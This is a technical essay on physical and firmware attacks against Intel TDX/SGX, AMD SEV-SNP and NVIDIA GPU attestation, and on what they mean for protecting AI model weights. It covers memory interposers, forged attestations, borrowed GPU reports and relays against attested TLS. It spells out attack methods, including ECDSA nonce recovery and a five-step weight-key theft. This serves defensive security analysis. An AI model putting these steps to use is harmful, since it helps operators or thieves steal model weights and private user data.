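In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an SGX attestation key with an attack called WireTap. They targeted a server with DDR4 memory, which is one generation older than the memory in current servers. SecurityWeek reports that they built their interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They slowed the memory traffic so that old equipment could record it, and forced the enclave's data out of the processor's cache so that it would cross the wires. They had the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

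They then used forged attestations against four blockchain networks. One was Secret Network, whose consensus seed researchers had obtained in 2022. A machine with a forged attestation joined Secret's test network and received that network's seed, according to the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues, who included members of the same group, extended the method to DDR5 memory and to TDX. They again spent less than $1,000, and they consider the work within reach of a hobbyist. Earlier work had put the cost of recording memory traffic at around $170,000, and some services that relied on TEEs had argued that only well-equipped laboratories could do it. The equipment could monitor only one of the server's 16 memory channels, but the attacker controls the operating system and can choose which data goes to that channel.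 An attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the essay on permissionless TEEs.

#### From repeated ciphertexts to the private key

An elliptic-curve signature involves two secrets, the permanent private key *d* and a new number *k* that the signer chooses for each signature. To sign, the program multiplies a fixed point on the curve by *k*. To save time, it calculates a table of small multiples of the point in advance, then works through *k* a few bits at a time. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* requires 64 steps. At each step, the program fetches the entry that matches the next four bits.

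Deterministic encryption gives every table entry a recognisable ciphertext. The researchers compiled a dictionary of these ciphertexts and looked up the one that appeared at each step. Each match revealed another piece of *k*, until they had all of it.

Knowing *k* for one signature is enough to calculate *d*. A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

s = (h + r·d) / k  (mod n)

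where *h* is the hash of the signed message and *n* is a published constant of the curve. Rearranging gives

d = (s·k − h) / r  (mod n)

Everything on the right is now known, so the attacker needs to observe only one signature.

Constant-time programming, a common defense in cryptographic software, doesn't prevent this. It ensures that a program's running time and the addresses it reads don't depend on the secret, but the values it handles still do, and deterministic encryption reveals when those values repeat. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the constant-time code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran in a confidential VM on a recent AMD processor. AMD's ciphertext hiding was available on that processor but doesn't protect against someone monitoring the wires to memory.

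### Why the forgeries received Intel's highest rating

On the Intel servers, the researchers extracted the provisioning certification key (PCK) from the provisioning certification enclave. They used it to certify attestation keys they had generated, then signed quotes containing nonsensical measurements with those keys. The quotes passed Intel's checks with the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust.

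That rating describes the security version in the PCK's certificate. The researchers took the key from a machine with all of Intel's updates, so the key's certificate was genuine and showed the latest version. Intel lowers the rating of old versions only after it releases a corrected one. In this case there was no corrected version for verifiers to require, and Intel told the researchers that microcode can't change how the memory encryption works.

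An update issued for another reason would give the machine a new PCK, but an attacker whose interposer was still in place could extract that key too. In 2022, Secret could block the processors vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and keep using the rest. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, every TDX-capable processor since the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable line is exposed to TEE.fail, so blocking them all would mean giving up TDX.

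A confidential GPU has a key in the same position as the PCK:

PCK → Intel attestation key → quote

device identity key → NVIDIA attestation key → report

A verifier can't tell whether a genuine quoting enclave generated the attestation key that a PCK certifies. An NVIDIA verifier likewise can't tell whether a genuine GPU generated the attestation key that a device identity key certifies. No one has publicly reported stealing an H100's device identity key, but TEE.fail shows that a thief who has the certifying key can certify false attestation keys in practice.

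A stolen NVIDIA key would also stay usable longer than a stolen PCK, because no update can replace the NVIDIA key. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without an NVIDIA key, because the stolen Intel key let them present a report from a GPU in another computer.

### DDRop: a false measurement written into memory

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an interposer that interferes with memory traffic, whereas WireTap and TEE.fail only observed it. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. Someone can install the interposer in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. It works at the memory's full speed. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made that attack easier to notice.

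DDRop exploits the lack of freshness, the other protection that servers gave up. Without it, the processor can't verify that the ciphertext it reads is the latest version. The interposer makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the old ciphertext stays in place and decrypts normally when the processor reads it back.

Earlier attacks instead used aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. Wilke's dissertation describes using it to forge attestation reports on SEV-SNP after brief physical access to the memory modules. Another aliasing attack, Battering RAM, gave attackers access to SGX memory. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), such attacks worked only on DDR4 because DDR5 changed the command format. DDRop avoids this problem because it doesn't alter addresses.

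#### How a discarded write changes what TDX signs

For each confidential VM, TDX keeps a table that translates the VM's addresses into locations in the server's memory. The table is encrypted, and only trusted Intel firmware called the TDX module may change it. When the table needs another page, the module first fills that page with empty entries.

The attacker starts their own VM and uses DDRop to discard those empty entries. The page then keeps its earlier contents, which the attacker has prepared to decrypt into entries of their choice. This worked every time and let the attacker's VM reach any location in the server's memory.

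One such location holds the launch measurement of the attacker's own VM. The researchers overwrote it with the measurement of a legitimate VM and requested an attestation. The TDX module returned a valid report with the false measurement. A VM with a backdoor could pass as one a customer had approved.

They also attacked other customers' VMs. TDX has a debugging function that lets the host read a VM's memory, and a flag in each VM's control data normally forbids its use. The attacker can write to that data but doesn't have the key that encrypts it, so whatever they write decrypts into random noise. The noise sets the flag to "allowed" half the time. If it fails, the attacker tries again, and the chance of ten failures in a row is

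(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Once the flag changes, the host copies the VM's memory in plaintext and then restores the original ciphertext. The VM keeps running, and its attestation shows nothing unusual.

TDX offers an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that detects when one VM has tampered with data encrypted under another VM's key. It would stop the debugging attack, which the researchers demonstrated only in the default mode. It doesn't stop the forged measurement, because the attacker changes their own VM's data under that VM's key. A model owner who required cryptographic integrity could still release a weight key to an impostor.

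### Fabricked and Mior: misdirecting AMD's security processor

DDRop requires an attacker to open the server, but researchers at ETH Zurich have forged AMD attestations without touching the hardware, by exploiting how the processor's parts communicate.

A modern AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by a network that AMD calls Infinity Fabric. The network carries each read or write to memory or to a device such as a graphics card. The routes depend on what the motherboard manufacturer has connected, so the manufacturer's startup firmware sets some of them. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted under SEV-SNP because the cloud operator can replace it. But AMD's security processor, which sets up the protection for confidential VMs, sends its own reads and writes over the same network.

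In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde worked out how to misuse this. SEV-SNP depends on the reverse map table (RMP), which lists each memory page's owner and the kinds of access allowed. The security processor fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts. The table is stored in ordinary memory, so it must also protect itself from the hypervisor.

The processor prevented the startup firmware from changing the routes to memory, but not the routes to devices. The researchers found that a device route takes precedence when the two conflict, so they could define one that covered the table's location in memory. The security processor's writes then went to the device, which left part of the table empty and let the hypervisor make unrestricted changes. The researchers used this to switch on debugging for a victim's VM and to forge attestation reports. Nothing checks the manufacturer's firmware for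 a signature, so their test server started with the altered version and activated SEV-SNP as usual.

They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD has since issued a fix. Mior, which became public in November 2026, is a separate flaw with a similar result. According to its website, *Mior* (2026), the attack diverts the security processor's reads as well as its writes to a device that the attacker controls.

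The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team used a graphics card because they believe the security processor reads back what it has written. The card stored the values and returned them correctly, so startup finished without an error even though part of the real table was never filled in.

With the table unprotected, the researchers turned on debugging for a confidential VM and read and changed its memory. This succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one, and the security processor signed reports that described the harmless VM. They tested only one processor, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may have the same flaw but had no suitable machines to test.

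In 2025, *RMPocalypse*, an attack by some of the same researchers, had already corrupted the table during startup. According to the project's website, overwriting eight bytes was enough to compromise the whole table. AMD has therefore had to repair the same startup procedure repeatedly. In *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the group argues that Infinity Fabric's configuration, which spans dozens of components, is too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally. The repeated flaws make it plausible that more will follow.

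In Fabricked and Mior, the real firmware used the real key in the normal way, but the data it signed was wrong. The attackers never ran code on the security processor or read its memory, so a hardware vault like Caliptra's would have made no difference.

### What changes when the signer is deceived

An attacker who has copied an attestation key can forge attestations without the chip, while one who deceives the signer needs the signer to be running for each forgery, so the two attacks call for different remedies.

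| | Copied key | Deceived signer |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | WireTap, TEE.fail | DDRop, Fabricked, Mior |
| Where the attacker can forge | On any computer, even if the original chip is switched off | Only on a server with the flaw |
| Certificate behind the forgery | The original chip's | The certificate of the server in use |
| Effect of revoking that certificate | Stops every forgery made with the key | Stops one server, and the attacker can prepare another |
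| Effect of repairing the flaw | None on keys already copied, unless verifiers refuse their version | Stops the forgeries once verifiers refuse unrepaired servers |

An attacker who tricks the signer instead of stealing its key has to keep using the flawed server, but that one server can produce attestations for computers elsewhere. A rogue VM can put any public key in the attestation's free field, including one that belongs to an ordinary machine in another building. The server's certificate would appear in all of these attestations, which could attract attention if the attacker used it too often.

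Revocation has little effect because the flaw is in the design rather than in one chip. An operator with a thousand vulnerable AMD servers has a thousand valid identities to use with Mior, none of which has leaked. The verifier would have to refuse every server with the flaw, even those run by honest operators. DDRop also requires an interposer for each server, but $159 is trivial compared with the price of the server.

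A repair helps more when the signer has been deceived, provided that verifiers can tell which machines have been repaired. AMD's versioned keys can help them do so. If AMD raises a version number along with its fix for Mior, a verifier can demand the new version's key. This works only if the chip's underlying secret is safe. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted that secret from AMD's Zen 3 server processors using only software, which would defeat the versioning.

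### The makers' position on physical attacks

Intel (2025) responded that WireTap and Battering RAM both fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It noted that it had described these limits in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, a public identifier for tracking a security flaw. When Chuang and colleagues reported TEE.fail, Intel announced that its position was unchanged.

AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. It gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

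AMD could not exclude Mior on these grounds, because the attack uses only software that SEV-SNP already treats as hostile. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send the accompanying platform firmware to server makers in December. Customers get the platform firmware from their server maker, just as SGX owners had to wait for a new BIOS. The attack became public in November, so at least some servers did not have the full fix by then.

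The makers have a reasonable case. Full protection against replayed data adds substantial overhead, and on personal computers it covered at most 512 MB, far too little for a large model. Data centres have locks, cameras and guards, and a customer who trusts the operator to secure the building may care mainly about software attacks. Intel and AMD also published the limits of their protections, so customers could have known about them.

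Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator. They found this especially among blockchain services, which may accept any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. Goodin (2025) notes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that cloud services, banks, defence contractors and AI companies also rely on these products. Some of them may have assumed more protection than the makers promise.

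How much this matters to a model owner depends on who runs the servers. If the owner runs them, an attacker must get past the owner's guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways this could happen, including a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery and a legal order to provide access. Governments could always afford the expensive equipment, but at the low price a single employee can afford the attack too, and DDRop needs only one short visit.

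If another company runs the servers, it has unlimited physical access to them, so the makers' position leaves out the party that attestation is meant to guard against. Intel advises those who rely on attestation to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, and says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying their certificates. This advice is sensible, but following it means trusting the operator's physical security as well as Intel's signature.

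### What protects the GPU, and what the CPU can undo

An H100's main memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so there is no socket where an attacker could insert an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package and reach much finer connections without breaking them. This packaging makes the H100's memory substantially harder to tap than the server's, even though NVIDIA leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted. An accelerator with separate, unencrypted memory modules would be even easier to read than the servers in TEE.fail.

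The device identity key is also less exposed than the PCK. Intel's provisioning certification enclave, which uses the PCK, runs on the server's main cores, and its data passes through the memory modules that TEE.fail monitored. On the H100, a small processor on the GPU uses the device identity key. Even if that processor keeps some of its data in the GPU's main memory, the data never leaves the package.

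A false measurement would probably also be harder to insert on the H100. Intel stores a VM's launch measurement in server memory, where DDRop could overwrite it. The NVIDIA engineer quoted earlier says the H100 collects its measurements in hardware registers that software can extend but not rewrite.

Fabricked and Mior raise the question of whether a host could interfere with the GPU's security processors despite the GPU's packaging. AMD's security processor also kept its key inside the chip, but the attack succeeded because untrusted firmware could change where the processor's reads and writes went. NVIDIA writes the firmware for the whole GPU and may have left fewer such settings to others. The host still controls the GPU's power, its connection to the server and some of its registers. Researchers would need to test whether anything the host can change affects the data that the security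 processors rely on, and the published work on the H100 doesn't report such a test.

#### An honest GPU attached to a rogue VM

The GPU's protections matter less if the CPU's attestation is false. Suppose an operator has an Intel server with a DDRop interposer and a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The operator starts a rogue VM, gives it the launch measurement the model owner expects, and assigns the GPU to it.

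The rogue VM requests a report from the H100 with the verifier's nonce, and the H100 returns an accurate one. The VM also obtains a CPU attestation that has a valid signature from Intel's chain but a false measurement. The verifier accepts both, and the key service encrypts the weight key to the VM's public key. The VM can then decrypt the weights and give them to the operator without needing to send them to the GPU.

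Every statement about the GPU in this example is true. The CPU and GPU also belong to the same machine, so proof of that would not expose the fraud. On an unrepaired AMD server, an operator could use Mior for the same purpose without installing an interposer. Mior requires the attacker to control a device such as a graphics card, and AI servers have connections for several.

An operator could also leave the approved VM in place and steal the weights from it. The VM decrypts them in its own memory before sending them to the GPU, so the debugging attacks in DDRop and Mior could copy them at that point. On Intel servers, the owner could prevent the DDRop version by requiring the optional integrity mode, if the verifier can reliably confirm that it is on.

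TEE.fail suggests another way to steal a weight key from an approved VM, without forging attestation. Chuang and colleagues recorded the memory traffic of Secret's enclave and extracted the private key that the enclave used to receive the network's master key. They then obtained the master key without using the PCK. A confidential VM also has to use a private key to decrypt the weight key it receives. If that private key leaks through memory traffic in a similar way, the operator could save the encrypted weight key as it arrives over the network and decrypt it separately.

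Software-only attacks can sometimes recover such keys too. Skyfall, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week as Mior, recovered a disk encryption key from a test VM on an AMD server. To simplify the test, the researchers altered the VM so that it paused while the key was in the processor's registers. According to The Hacker News, they think a real attacker could reach the same moment by stepping through the VM's instructions. AMD has released a microcode fix.

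No equivalent update is available for the memory encryption that TEE.fail and DDRop exploit. NVIDIA leaves protecting the server's memory to the CPU's maker, and Intel and AMD exclude interposers from the attacks they promise to protect against. When a model owner rents an H100 in a server with one of their CPUs, no manufacturer promises to protect the weights from a $159 interposer while they are in the server's memory, before they reach the GPU.

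## GPU attestations borrowed from another machine

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can claim to have a confidential GPU without having one. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this in TEE.fail without stealing an NVIDIA key. They signed a false TDX attestation with the Intel key they had read from memory traffic, then presented it with a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer.

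The researchers deceived two applications that rely on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged software in TDX virtual machines. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which are documents containing runnable code, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection, so an operator could have read a chat that the user had been told was private. According to Goodin, the researchers used copies of the services' infrastructure, so they did not expose real users' data.

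The researchers wrote that they didn't own a GPU, and Goodin describes the GPU as one the attacker runs. A rented GPU would fit both descriptions. The H100, H200, B100 and B200 all have the weakness that lets an attacker borrow another machine's attestation.

### What each chip signs

Intel's quote describes the VM and its processor, and NVIDIA's report describes the GPU. Neither chip signs a statement about the other.

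A verifier can send both chips the same nonce, which shows that they both signed after the verifier chose it. But whoever receives the nonce can forward it, so the chips could be in different countries. An attack on a model owner's key service would go as follows:

1. The attacker requests a weight key from an ordinary computer and receives a nonce.
2. They forward the nonce to a second computer, which has a genuine GPU in confidential mode. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce.
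3. On the first computer, they write a quote with the measurement the owner expects, the nonce and their own public key, and sign it using the stolen Intel key.
4. The verifier checks the quote against Intel's certificates and the report against NVIDIA's. Both pass.
5. The key service encrypts the weight key to the attacker's public key.

The GPU's report is accurate, but the GPU never receives the weights. The verifier wrongly treats this GPU as attached to the VM described in the quote.

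Verification services can also miss a GPU attestation borrowed from another machine. According to Intel's documentation, Intel Trust Authority's combined check collects independent evidence from the VM and the GPU. The GPU can be in a local or remote server, as long as that server runs the GPU's driver, so a report from another computer would not look unusual.

### Why an approved VM can trust its GPU

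The GPU's attestation is much more useful to software inside a genuine confidential VM. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu and colleagues report that the VM's driver and the GPU use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices, for their Diffie–Hellman exchange.

Under SPDM, the GPU signs a record of the key exchange that includes its own half. The host carries the messages but cannot replace the GPU's half with its own, because it lacks the GPU's private signing key. If it forwards the messages unchanged, it can't compute the shared secret. The VM can therefore be confident that it shares its session keys with the chip that signed. For secrecy, knowing which chip holds those keys matters much more than knowing where the chip is, because even if the host found a way to forward the traffic to a GPU in another building, only that GPU could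 decrypt the weights.

A remote model owner doesn't take part in this exchange and has to rely on the VM's software to do it properly. The CPU's attestation shows that the VM runs the approved software, which sends weights only to a GPU that passes its checks. If that attestation is false, the owner has no reason to believe that anyone checked the GPU. Gu and colleagues similarly conclude that compromising the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well.

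*PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of generative models, requires the VM to obtain an attestation from its GPU, but it doesn't cover attacks that use memory interposers or physically swapped GPUs. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to controls such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs from attacks like TEE.fail, but only the physical controls help once an attacker can forge TDX attestations.

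The consequences of a theft depend on which chip's key the attacker has:

| | Stolen CPU key, intact GPU key | Stolen GPU key, intact CPU key |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker runs | An ordinary program on any computer | The owner's approved VM with an emulated GPU |
| What they need from the other chip | A fresh report from any genuine confidential GPU | A genuine attestation of the approved VM |
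| When they get the weights | When the key service releases the weight key | When the VM loads weights onto the emulated GPU |
| How much they get | The whole model | The part of the model meant for that GPU |

A stolen CPU attestation key is more useful than a stolen GPU key, because the thief can skip the difficult work of emulating a GPU and can borrow reports from a different genuine GPU each time. Revoking a borrowed GPU's certificate would make verifiers reject a chip whose key never leaked, and the thief could rent another.

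### Adding the GPU's report to the CPU's attestation

The simplest way to bind the two attestations is to have the VM put a hash of the GPU's report in the free field of its own quote:

free field = hash(nonce, VM's public key, GPU's report)

The verifier computes the same hash from the report it received. If the values differ, someone has substituted another GPU's report.

Including a hash of the GPU's report in the VM's quote would stop an operator who has an approved VM but no stolen keys. Suppose the GPU in their server has outdated firmware. Without the hash, they could send the verifier the VM's genuine quote along with a report from an up-to-date GPU elsewhere. With the hash, the software in the VM selects the report. For this to work, the software must use the report from the GPU with which it shares session keys. If it accepts a report collected by a program on the host, the VM's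 genuine quote could contain the hash of a borrowed report.

The hash doesn't help against a stolen Intel key, because the thief can compute the correct hash of a borrowed report and write it into the forged quote. It doesn't help against DDRop or Mior either, since the rogue VM controls the contents of the free field. It also doesn't expose a stolen GPU key, because the approved VM would accurately record the report of an emulated GPU.

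A verifier could also bind the GPU's report to the VM by requiring the GPU's nonce to include a hash of the VM's public key. This would prevent an attacker from reusing a report that someone else's service had requested. But a GPU signs whatever nonce its driver supplies, so an attacker who rents a GPU and controls its driver could still get a suitable report.

### Composite tokens for Azure

A model owner may not want to check several kinds of evidence. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a common format for the result of these checks. They work for Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. The format covers TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is an individual Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, not a standard.

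Under the proposal, a verifier checks the CPU, the VM's startup and each GPU, then issues one token with all the results. The token also contains a temporary public key that the model owner can use to encrypt a secret. Owners are expected to release secrets only if the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and bound to the others.

The token has an optional field for that last condition, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft doesn't define how a verifier should prove the binding, so one verifier might write "true" after comparing hashes, while another might write it based on the cloud operator's records. A model owner would have to find out which method their verifier uses, and refuse to release a key if the field is missing or "unknown".

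Another danger is that a key service might read only a token's overall result and miss warnings elsewhere in the token. The draft's sample token, which is only meant to show the format, has an overall result of "affirming", the positive rating. Yet it lists the processor's status as "OutOfDate" with two Intel security advisories, and it lists two groups of GPU measurements for which the verifier found no reference values.

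Kostal and colleagues assume that the hardware stays the same after the check, so the platform must prevent anyone from attaching another GPU later. They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. The second assumption is a serious limitation for large models, which often run across several GPUs that constantly exchange data.

The draft offers some evidence on whether a GPU's certificates record its firmware. It has the verifier compare firmware information in the GPU's certificate chain with reference values, and its sample includes a Blackwell chip. If Blackwell's attestation certificates contain that information, a stolen attestation key would be less useful, as on BlueField-3, but a report borrowed from a genuine GPU would still pass verification.

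A composite token also doesn't protect against a forged CPU attestation. The verifier would accept the forged quote and the borrowed GPU report, then sign a valid token containing the attacker's temporary public key.

### Attaching the GPU directly

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) moves more of the binding into hardware. It is a standard from PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCI Express, which connects a server's CPU to its GPUs. Without TDISP, encrypted data passes through shared memory, called a bounce buffer in NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper.

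With TDISP, trusted firmware on the CPU (the TDX module on Intel servers) helps establish an encrypted link to the GPU, and the GPU locks its security settings. The VM checks the GPU's evidence and, if it accepts the evidence, lets the GPU read and write its private memory directly. If the host then changes a locked setting, the GPU leaves its trusted state and loses this direct access.

TDISP helps the VM identify the device it is using more reliably, so a carelessly written program in the VM is less likely to confuse its own GPU with one elsewhere. The Azure draft also has a field for the purpose of each GPU attestation, so a verifier set up for TDISP can reject a report made for another mode. The draft's sample token uses the bounce buffer.

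The remote owner still learns about the GPU's attachment through the CPU's attestation, so a thief with Intel's key can claim a TDISP connection that doesn't exist. An operator with DDRop might even make the connection real by attaching a genuine GPU to a rogue VM.

A forged CPU attestation defeats all three of these repairs. A repair would have to keep the weight key away from the CPU to withstand this attack. For example, the GPU could generate a key pair, put the public key in its signed report, and keep the private key inside the chip. The owner would encrypt the weight key with that public key, so a thief who had only borrowed the GPU's report could not decrypt the weight key.

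But the thief could send the encrypted weight key to the borrowed GPU and have it decrypt the model. On current GPUs, whoever controls the VM can make the GPU copy its memory back to the VM. The GPU would therefore also have to block any export of the weights, even one its driver requested. NVIDIA's published descriptions of confidential mode don't include such a restriction.

### Connections diverted to another server

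A similar gap can appear between a verifier and the VM itself. Key services usually communicate over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects websites. In ordinary TLS, a server proves its identity with a certificate, and attested TLS adds evidence about the server's hardware and software.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two attested protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard. Both replace the usual certificate with attestation evidence. The server signs part of the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection, with a temporary key named in the evidence. The client can therefore confirm that the server has acceptable software, but not that it is the server the client wanted to reach.

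This allows a diversion attack, in which someone who controls the network redirects the client to a different server that also passes attestation. Diversion would do little harm if every such server were safe, but an attacker who has compromised one could send it the connections meant for all the others.

#### Seven ways to bind evidence to a connection

In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker's computer, which forwards attestation evidence from a genuine server. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined this attack with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for weaknesses. They tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake, and all were vulnerable.

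| | Value included in the evidence | Systems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's AI system, as listed in July 2026 |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
| 3 | An early exporter, computed from the client's first message | None listed |
| 4 | The server's temporary public key | None listed |
| 5 | Values 2 and 3 | None listed |
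| 6 | Values 2 and 4 | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, and Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Values 2, 3 and 4 | A version of the draft IETF standard |

The updated entry for Meta comes from Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

A nonce prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system that originally lacked this protection. Someone who compromised the TEE once could save its attestation and its TLS keys, then impersonate the server indefinitely. With a nonce, the attacker needs fresh evidence for each connection but can get it by forwarding the nonce to a genuine server.

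Adding the server's public key to the attestation evidence makes the attack harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. If that key leaks, the attacker can present the genuine server's evidence over their own connection.

Combining the values doesn't solve the problem because of the order of the TLS handshake. The client and server first agree on keys that protect the rest of the handshake. The server then sends its evidence and signs. Both sides derive the keys for application data only after the server's final handshake message, using a record of everything up to that point. These keys would protect a weight key sent over the connection. The server has already sent the evidence by then, so the evidence can't include a value that depends on the finished record.

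#### CVE-2026-33697

NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes a relay attack on Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. The attack affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The developers redesigned their attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but this did not remove the weakness. No patch was available when the entry appeared in March 2026.

An attacker first has to extract the server's temporary TLS key, for example through physical access or a side channel. This is difficult, but TEE.fail makes it more plausible, since Chuang and colleagues extracted a comparable private key from Secret Network's enclave. *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and the attack's complexity as high.

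Sardar and colleagues contrast this score with 5.9 for Fabricked and argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that claim. WireTap and TEE.fail have no scores because the chip makers exclude physical attacks, and the attack on Cocos AI may itself begin with physical access.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the flaw is in one method of binding attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative that checks the attestation before delivering secrets. The distinction is fair, because if a key service encrypts the weight key to a public key in the VM's attestation, an attacker who only relays the evidence can't decrypt it. An attacker who has extracted the VM's private key still could.

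#### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend moving attestation to after the TLS handshake. Both ends of the connection can then compute an exporter, a value derived from that connection's secrets. The VM can include this value in its attestation, and the client can compare it with its own. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the VM, which have different exporters, so the comparison fails.

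The IETF draft was withdrawn in July 2026, and Privasys switched to post-handshake attestation in September. Sardar and colleagues considered both Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable that month.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes binding evidence to the server's half of the Diffie–Hellman exchange instead. The server creates a new half for each full handshake, so a thief would need a secret from that particular connection. The method works without changes to the server's TLS software. However, the half it binds to is public, and Sardar and colleagues argue that preventing relays requires a secret that both ends share.

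A secure connection to the VM doesn't show which GPU the VM uses. To cover the whole path, a key service could require one CPU attestation that contains both the connection's exporter and a hash of the GPU's report. This would stop an operator without stolen keys from substituting either the server or the GPU's report, as long as the approved software fills in both values correctly. Someone with a stolen Intel key could fill in both values themselves, using the exporter from their own connection and the report of a rented GPU.

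## Revoking keys across a fleet of GPUs

A thief who copies a GPU's device identity key can use it until verifiers reject the GPU's certificate. Waiting for the certificate to expire won't help, since the GPU's certificate chain in Intel's (2026) sample attestation result for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs expires on 31 December 9999. No update can replace the key either, so to stop the thief, NVIDIA has to revoke the certificate and verifiers have to learn of the revocation.

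### NVIDIA's three services

Verifiers can consult three online services from NVIDIA. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies signed files that list the expected measurements for each driver and firmware version. A second service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to report whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) carries out the whole check. It receives a GPU's report and certificates, consults the other two services, and returns a signed result that a key service can compare with its policy.

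The OCSP service opened in July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, and covers both the H100's device certificates and the certificates behind its reference files. When a verifier queries a certificate, the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the revocation reason among the details a verifier can see.

Model owners who don't want NVIDIA to judge each report through NRAS can run NVIDIA's verification software on their own machines. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that this software still gets its reference files and certificate statuses from NVIDIA.

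### How long a "good" answer lasts

An OCSP response is a signed statement with its own expiry time. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows an example from September 2024, for a certificate for reference files, that expired 24 hours after it was produced. If responses about GPUs last equally long, a verifier could accept a stolen identity for up to a day after NVIDIA revokes it.

Verifiers can save responses so that they don't have to request them again at every attestation. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes software that keeps a response for as long as the verifier chooses, but never past its expiry. According to IETF notes on the RIM service, however, that service's responses carry no caching instructions, so each verifier decides how long to keep a reference file. An old file does little harm as long as the verifier still checks the status of the certificate that signed it.

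An attacker who controls the verifier's network connection could also save a "good" answer about a GPU and replay it after NVIDIA revokes the certificate. To prevent this, the verifier can put a nonce in its request, and the service then includes that nonce in its signed answer. This nonce is different from the one the GPU signs in its attestation report. The standard for OCSP nonces, published by the RFC Editor, warns that a server may leave the nonce out even when the verifier asked for one. If the verifier accepts answers without a nonce, an attacker can still replay an old answer that never had one, but only until that answer expires.

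Replaying an old OCSP response is easiest when the verifier runs in a VM on the operator's server, because the operator carries all of the verifier's traffic. NRAS makes its status checks from NVIDIA's side, which the operator does not control. Either way, the attestation result records whether the OCSP nonce matched and whether the response's signature was valid, so a key service can require both. NVIDIA's example command for the OCSP service disables the nonce and the signature check, which is fine for trying out the service but would be dangerous in a system that releases weight keys.

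### When a verifier can't reach NVIDIA

If a certificate status check fails, NVIDIA's tools retry and then stop with an error, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. NRAS also returns an error, with no result, if it can't get a certificate's status or if the status is "revoked" or "unknown". If a verifier instead accepted GPUs whenever the check failed, an operator could get a revoked GPU accepted by blocking the connection to the OCSP service.

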